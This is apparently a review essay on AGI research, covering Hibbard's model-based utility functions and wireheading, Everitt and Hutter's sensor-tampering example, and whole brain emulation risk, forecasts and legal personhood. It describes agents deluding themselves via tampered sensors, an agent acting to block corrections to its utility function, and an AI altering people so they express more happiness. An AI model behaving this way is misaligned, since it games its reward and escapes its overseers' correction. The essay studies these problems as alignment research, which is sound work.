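An agent that could rewrite its own program might get around all this by adopting a utility function that favours delusion. Hibbard therefore considered an agent that chooses two things after every history: its next action, and the policy that will make its choices from then on. It judges both by its present utility function. His Proposition 4 states that such an agent can always do best by keeping its present policy, and will do so, under three assumptions:

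- The agent discounts future utility by the same factor at every step.
- The environment can neither read nor change the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only if the change is a strict improvement.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent would do strictly better by taking an action and switching to a new policy than by keeping the old one. The new policy must then beat the old one when both start with that same action. Since the action is the same, the possible observations and their probabilities are the same, so the new policy must do better after at least one of those observations. But the old policy, by definition, already makes the best available choice after every history, so no such new policy can exist.

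The agent uses its current goals to evaluate a future self with different goals, and by that standard a change of goals cannot help. Hibbard (2013) compares this to drug use in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that as an addict he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him, and he values them now.

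The proposition doesn't prevent the agent from learning, because it covers only choices that the agent evaluates by looking forward, and the agent improves its model by looking back at its history. The proposition also doesn't depend on the utility function being model-based, which limits its value for safety. A reward-seeking agent that wants to use the delusion box would be just as unwilling to give up that goal.

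The assumption about the environment is strong because a real agent runs on hardware that other people and machines can reach. Heinisch asked what would happen if the part of memory that holds the utility function could change, whether by accident, because programmers corrected a mistake, or because the agent was trying to wirehead. The answer depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future. Heinisch imagined offering an agent maximum utility in exchange for becoming a simpleton that repeats one action forever. An agent that judges everything by its final utility function will always accept. An agent that adds up the utility it will experience at each step, measured by whatever function it has at the time, will accept if the gain is large enough. A commenter on the post described an agent that knows its goals may change but judges the future by its present ones, and this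 agent would refuse.

Hibbard later saw that preserving goals could itself be a problem. In the 2015 book, he notes that a model-based utility function is only as good as the model, so the agent should update the function as the model improves. But the agent might calculate that these updates would make it less successful as measured by its current function, and act to remove them. His initial remedy was to divide the work between two agents. The first learns a model without acting in the world, and the second acts on a utility function derived from that model. The designers can then decide how much the first agent should learn before the second one starts.

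### What the examples leave open

Hibbard acknowledged that he had two examples, not a proof covering a broad class of agents. The argument about John Smith's camera suggests that the idea applies more widely, but it assumes that the agent has correctly learned what its tampering does. Hibbard conceded in 2013 that the agent needs an accurate model, but replied that an inaccurate one would cause simpler and more serious failures anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair reply about random errors, but an agent that searches for high utility may be drawn to the errors in its model that make things look better than they are.

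Another gap in the proposal is that Hibbard assumed the agent would have algorithms for matching a specification to the right part of its model. He cited research on recognising people and objects, but in his examples a phrase only has to pick out one of three variables. In a model of the real world, "John Smith's health" might match a medical record, a reading on a monitor or the state of Smith's body. An agent whose goal was the monitor reading would again face the problem of self-deception.

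An agent in a completely predictable world would also lose its reason to keep observing once it had an accurate model, because it could work out everything else. Hibbard acknowledged this in 2012, and answered in the book that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. Even in a predictable world, the agent would be indifferent to the delusion box, since it would have nothing to gain from that either.

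Dewey's problem is harder to avoid, because an agent can model the world accurately and still satisfy its goal in a way nobody wanted. Hibbard admitted in 2015 that a proposal he made in 2001 had this flaw. He had suggested that AI should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and use it as a reward. Such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness. His revised design evaluates future events by the values people hold at an earlier time, so that the agent can't raise its score by changing what people value.

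### When the agent must also learn its goal

Other writers took up the idea of tying utility to the world. A footnote in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, citing Dewey and Hibbard, is about a future AI whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs, rather than reinforcement learners, which may hijack their own rewards.

Tom Everitt and Hutter gave the most detailed response in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They accept that Hibbard "argues convincingly" that his kind of agent does not wirehead, but they give a simpler explanation. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility of the resulting state of the world. The reward signal is not part of that calculation, so the agent has no reason to tamper with it.

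Everitt and Hutter add the condition that the utility function must ignore the state of the agent's own sensors. A tampered sensor is also part of the world, so a designer could write a utility function about the world that gave the highest value to a sensor stuck at 1, and an agent with that function would delude itself. In a footnote, they report Hibbard's private objection that his model-based functions are "different in spirit" from their version. They reply that a similar argument seems to work for both. The functions differ at least formally, because theirs assigns a value to a state of the world, while his also takes in the whole history of actions and observations.

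Their main criticism is the practical one that someone has to write the utility function by hand. This is difficult if the goal is as vague as making people happy, and harder still if the agent represents the world in a form its designers can't read, as a neural network does. The agent could instead learn the utility function from rewards, but this brings wireheading back in another form.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate self-deception with a chess-playing agent that is unsure what its designers want. It assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to losing being worth +1. A neutral result is worth 0 in either case. Losing therefore has an expected value of −⅔ + ⅓ = −⅓, so the agent ought to avoid it. But the agent could lose on purpose and also rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. That reward would make it conclude that its designers wanted it to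 lose, and by its new beliefs it would have scored 1. It would have manipulated the evidence about its goal instead of pursuing the goal it had thought most likely.

The proposed solution restricts which actions the agent may take. Before acting, the agent makes two predictions of the reward it will observe, one from its model of the world and one from its beliefs about the utility function. The two agree if the sensor works properly. If the agent plans to rig the sensor, the first prediction is a reward of 1 with certainty and the second is not, so the agent may not take that action. Under this rule, losing on purpose is worth −⅓ again, so the agent prefers the neutral result.

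They also tried this in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the setting that reported the maximum reward. The restricted agent chose only from permitted states, which all had an accurate sensor in most versions of the simulation. However, the mathematical result covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The designer must also make sure that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree when its sensors are working.

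Both solutions also need an agent whose beliefs about the world are available to the rest of its program. An agent that learns which actions bring reward without building an explicit model has no such model in which to look for John Smith. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, note that researchers often preferred such agents because they avoid planning that takes a lot of computation. One example was DQN, which outperformed people on most of a set of Atari video games.

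## What did the brain emulation issue say about danger, timing and legal status?

JAGI's issue dated December 2013, *Brain Emulation and Connectomics*, focused on whole brain emulation, the still hypothetical copying of a scanned brain into working software. Connectomics is the mapping of connections between neurons. The guest editors were Diana Deca and Randal Koene. Koene, a neuroscientist, had proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and founded Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes the technology. Besides their editorial and the four papers on danger, timing and law, the issue contains two papers by Sergio Pissanetzky and Felix Lanzalaco on "causal mathematical logic" and one by Leslie Seymour on consciousness.

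### The brain as a set of black boxes

An emulation has to reproduce the processes inside a person's brain, not just the person's behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. Because an emulation would reproduce the brain's processes, it would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

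The editorial by Koene and Deca (2014), *Whole Brain Emulation seeks to Implement a Mind and its General Intelligence through System Identification*, refers in its title to an engineering method for working out what a device does from its inputs and outputs. Koene (2012) had already made the case for this method at the AGI conference, in *Toward Tractable AGI*. He argued that the most elegant mathematical designs for general intelligence may need far too much computation, while the human brain has built-in short-cuts that work in the real world, so researchers could derive a practical general intelligence from it.

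The engineer treats a piece of the brain as a black box and looks for a function that predicts its output from its recent inputs. One way to write such a function, in simplified form, is

f(x) = h₀ + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + …

where each x is the input at one recent moment and each h is a number to estimate from recordings. The first sum covers the effect of each input separately, and the second covers pairs. A neuron that fires only when two signals arrive close together needs the second sum. The numbers multiply quickly, however. A history of 20 moments needs 20 values for single inputs, 400 for pairs and 8,000 for triples.

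Theodore Berger's laboratory used this method to build a chip for the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed to form new memories. The chip takes signals from one region of the hippocampus and sends its output to another. It is meant to help patients with damage from strokes or injuries. Koene wanted to extend the approach to the whole brain, which is far too complex to treat as one box. Researchers would have to divide it into small boxes, record enough from each to find its function, and trace the connections between them.

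Koene thought that predicting when neurons fire electrical pulses was a good first target, because the senses, the muscles and learning all depend on that timing. He acknowledged that other cells and signals might matter too. A harder problem is that many different settings of the small boxes could explain the same recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this problem remains, and that researchers need to stimulate or silence particular neurons as well as record them passively. Carboncopies acknowledges that the formal problem of brain emulation has received little attention.

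### Why the order of discoveries might matter

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) assumed only that emulation has a non-zero chance of appearing within a century. They asked whether it had predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether policy could make it safer. According to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, emulations might become very powerful because they could think faster than people by running on faster hardware, and because people could copy them repeatedly.

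Both reasons depend on computing power, which helps explain Eckersley and Sandberg's main conclusion that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner. On slower processors, the first emulations would be few and expensive, and might think no faster than people. Their numbers and speed would grow as computers improved, giving society time to adapt. If emulation arrived after several more decades of progress in computing, a project could run huge numbers of fast emulations almost at once.

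In a companion working paper, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough. He then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy at that point, because an emulation at roughly that price could compete economically with a person. If computing was the last requirement to arrive, a million dollars would buy between a thousandth of an emulation and one. If scanning or neuroscience came last, it could buy billions or far more, though Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme cases.

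The order also affects how much warning people get. If computing power comes last, emulations of small animals will show that the method works long before anyone can run a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could be sudden, perhaps after most people have stopped paying attention.

"Sooner" therefore means earlier relative to progress in computing. Computing power was the final obstacle in 56 per cent of Sandberg's scenarios, and in those scenarios faster progress in brain science alone would not have made emulation arrive earlier.

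Second, Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because this would increase the initial population of emulations. They called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. In his working paper, Sandberg suggests one reason the order could matter. If scanning comes last, a few brains might become the templates for a great many emulations, and the values and weaknesses of those few people would then have enormous influence. If laboratories had already stored many scans, the first emulations could be more varied.

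But this advice partly conflicts with the first conclusion. If scans accumulate while neuroscience lags, computers keep improving in the meantime, and the eventual breakthrough is more likely to be sudden. Early scanning would help most if neuroscience caught up soon afterwards.

Copying a brain also poses a problem whichever technology comes first. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that an exact emulation of a healthy brain would inherit the human tendency to develop mental disorders. They name Eckersley and Sandberg's paper among those that had not explored this. The argument follows almost directly from the definition of emulation, but the problem matters more if one vulnerable brain becomes the template for thousands of workers.

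### Attackers, defenders and open research

Eckersley and Sandberg also connected the danger to computer security, because emulations need processor time. They concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners could enforce their property rights in that time, since anyone who wanted a million emulations would have to buy or rent the machines to run them. If processor time were easy to steal, an attacker could run a workforce or an army on other people's computers, and emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between states.

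*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* includes a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins". In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum thread from the science fiction project Orion's Arm, one participant pointed out that the attacker need not be human, since a capable AI of another kind would probably find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulated person.

Whether researchers should publish their methods and code also depends on whether computers can be made secure. If they can, openness would let many groups build and study emulations, so no single group would have the technology to itself. If computers will inevitably be deeply insecure, publication would also help whoever is best at stealing computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg thought some arguments favoured the more secure future, so they tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software.

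*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises an objection that applies even if computers are secure. Researchers must make partial emulations before a whole one, and the partial ones could help other researchers build dangerous AI. An open project would share its discoveries with everyone, and a faster one would make them earlier. This is a serious problem for Eckersley and Sandberg's policy because the harm could come years before anyone had a human emulation to make safe.

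### Two approaches to forecasting

The issue's two forecasting papers start from the technologies that emulation requires. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered whether it could arrive by 2063. They identified four requirements:

- scanning a brain;
- translating the scan into a model;
- running the model on a computer;
- simulating a body and surroundings for it.

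They were especially uncertain about whether engineers could develop tiny probes to record from neurons throughout a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties and thought the most likely was that emulation succeeds and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends". This is weaker than predicting that emulation will probably arrive by 2063, because the most likely of four scenarios can still have a probability below one half.

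Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that most forecasts cover only part of the network of technologies that emulation needs. A slow technology in the part they leave out could delay everything else. If each requirement independently has an 80 per cent chance of being ready by a certain date, the chance that all are ready is 41 per cent with four requirements and 11 per cent with ten.

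Alstott also showed that forecasters can identify bottlenecks even when their estimates are noisy. For example, if they expect most of the technologies in the 2040s and one in the 2080s, errors of ten years won't usually change which comes last. Researchers could then work on that one to bring emulation closer. Eth and colleagues' four broad requirements are open to Alstott's criticism, since each contains many smaller technologies. However, their concern about probes is an example of the kind of bottleneck he wanted forecasters to find.

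Sandberg's working paper estimates that, if brain emulation ever arrives, there is a 50 per cent chance it will come before 2064, with the middle half of outcomes between 2053 and 2080. In 20 per cent of the model's scenarios, computers never became powerful enough. Counting those failures lowers the chance by 2064 to about 40 per cent, and that figure still depends on the assumption that neuroscientists can eventually turn a scan into a working brain. With an older set of data on computing power, 51 per cent of scenarios failed. Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses and advised readers to treat its predictions with a good deal of caution.

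Other writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 50 per cent probability by 2064 without the condition and attributes the figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made more progress in mapping brains than in recording their activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that several complete maps of the neurons and connections in adult fruit fly brains now exist. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

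Since 2008, recording has also improved by about a factor of 100 when the number of neurons and the speed of measurement are combined. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, notes that researchers can now record from every neuron in some small animals. But no method has yet passed Zanichelli and colleagues' stricter test in any animal, which requires detecting individual pulses in more than 90 per cent of a brain's neurons at once. They expect recordings from individual neurons to remain limited in larger brains for the foreseeable future, which supports Eth and colleagues' worry about probes.

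Alstott's warning about overlooked bottlenecks has also held up. Sandberg modelled only processing speed, because he expected enough storage to be available many years earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues now identify memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains. Large computer clusters have run simulations approaching the scale of a human brain, but with simplified biology. The more basic problem is a lack of data, especially maps and recordings from the same animal.

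A fruit fly may provide an early test. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, Koene guessed that the first draft emulation of a fly's brain was at least 15 to 17 years away, so no earlier than about 2029 to 2031. Whole-brain models of the fly now reproduce some known circuit activity, but most leave out important biology, such as the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Koene considered the fly a better guide to mammals than the much-studied worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons do not fire pulses and are nearly all different from one another.

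Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is fairly optimistic, calling it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google tool that can check about 67,200 cubic microns of traced brain tissue an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would take nearly 15,000 hours, and a human brain contains more than a million cubic millimetres. Many machines could share the work, but the tool would still have to become much faster or cheaper.

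If mapping stays ahead of neuroscience while computers improve, emulation could arrive suddenly, as Sandberg described, rather than early and gradually, which he and Eckersley considered safest.

### What if other AI comes first?

The order of discoveries matters less if another form of AI reaches human level before emulation does. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought emulations would not come soon and, if they ever came, would probably arrive in the distant future or after AGI. One expert listed the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, among the projects that had failed to meet their ambitious goals. The survey also noted that AI could speed up work on emulation. Sandberg had raised the possibility of a late arrival in a 2023 keynote, listed in the Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) under a title ending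 in "Too Little, Too Late?"

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work and are not obviously more trustworthy. It concludes that investing in emulation before AGI would be worthwhile mainly if emulations could greatly reduce the risk and a worldwide moratorium on AI gave the technology time to mature, both of which its author considers unlikely.

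Carboncopies defends emulation research as a hedge, because further progress may depend on ideas from the human brain if enlarging AI systems stops being worthwhile. That hedge becomes less valuable as other AI advances, and the argument is about making AI more capable rather than safer. Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions are therefore most useful if emulation arrives first or AI development pauses. Their question about who can steal computing power would also matter for other AI, since it too can run as many copies as the available computers allow.

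### Legal persons

*The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (Muzyka, 2014) considers the legal implications of granting personhood rights to AIs and emulated humans. Muzyka raised the subject because new technology was changing how people understood intelligence, cognition and personhood. At six pages, the paper is the shortest of the four on danger, timing and law.

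The keywords of *The Outline of Personhood Law* include "corporate personhood", "legal person" and "infomorph", a being that exists as information. A legal person doesn't have to be human. A company is a legal person because it can own property, make contracts and go to court.

An emulated human might claim to be someone who already had rights, and a court would have to decide who owned that person's house if the original was still alive or there were ten copies. An AI designed from scratch has no earlier life on which to base such a claim. A company might be a closer comparison, but an imperfect one, because companies act through people whom a court can punish, and an AI might not.

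Muzyka's paper was the closest JAGI came to machine ethics in these years, although it is about what the law should grant AIs and emulated humans, not how they should behave. Legal personhood also doesn't settle moral status, since a company has rights without having feelings. Sandberg (2014) addressed moral status in *Ethics of brain emulations*, published in another journal's special issue on AI risk. He considered the status of emulated animals uncertain and proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them.

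Later writers have questioned the comparisons that such legal arguments often rely on. In *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity*, Wojtczak (2021) rejects the idea that sentience and reason are the criteria for legal status. Wojtczak also warns that analogies with animals or companies suggest that entities can be ranked on a single scale by how similar they are to humans.

Legal status could also affect safety. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) warns against both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. Efforts to avoid these dangers can conflict in Eckersley and Sandberg's secure world, where the owner of the processors decides which emulations keep running. That control might prevent a dangerous population explosion, but switching off an emulation could be homicide if it is legally a person.
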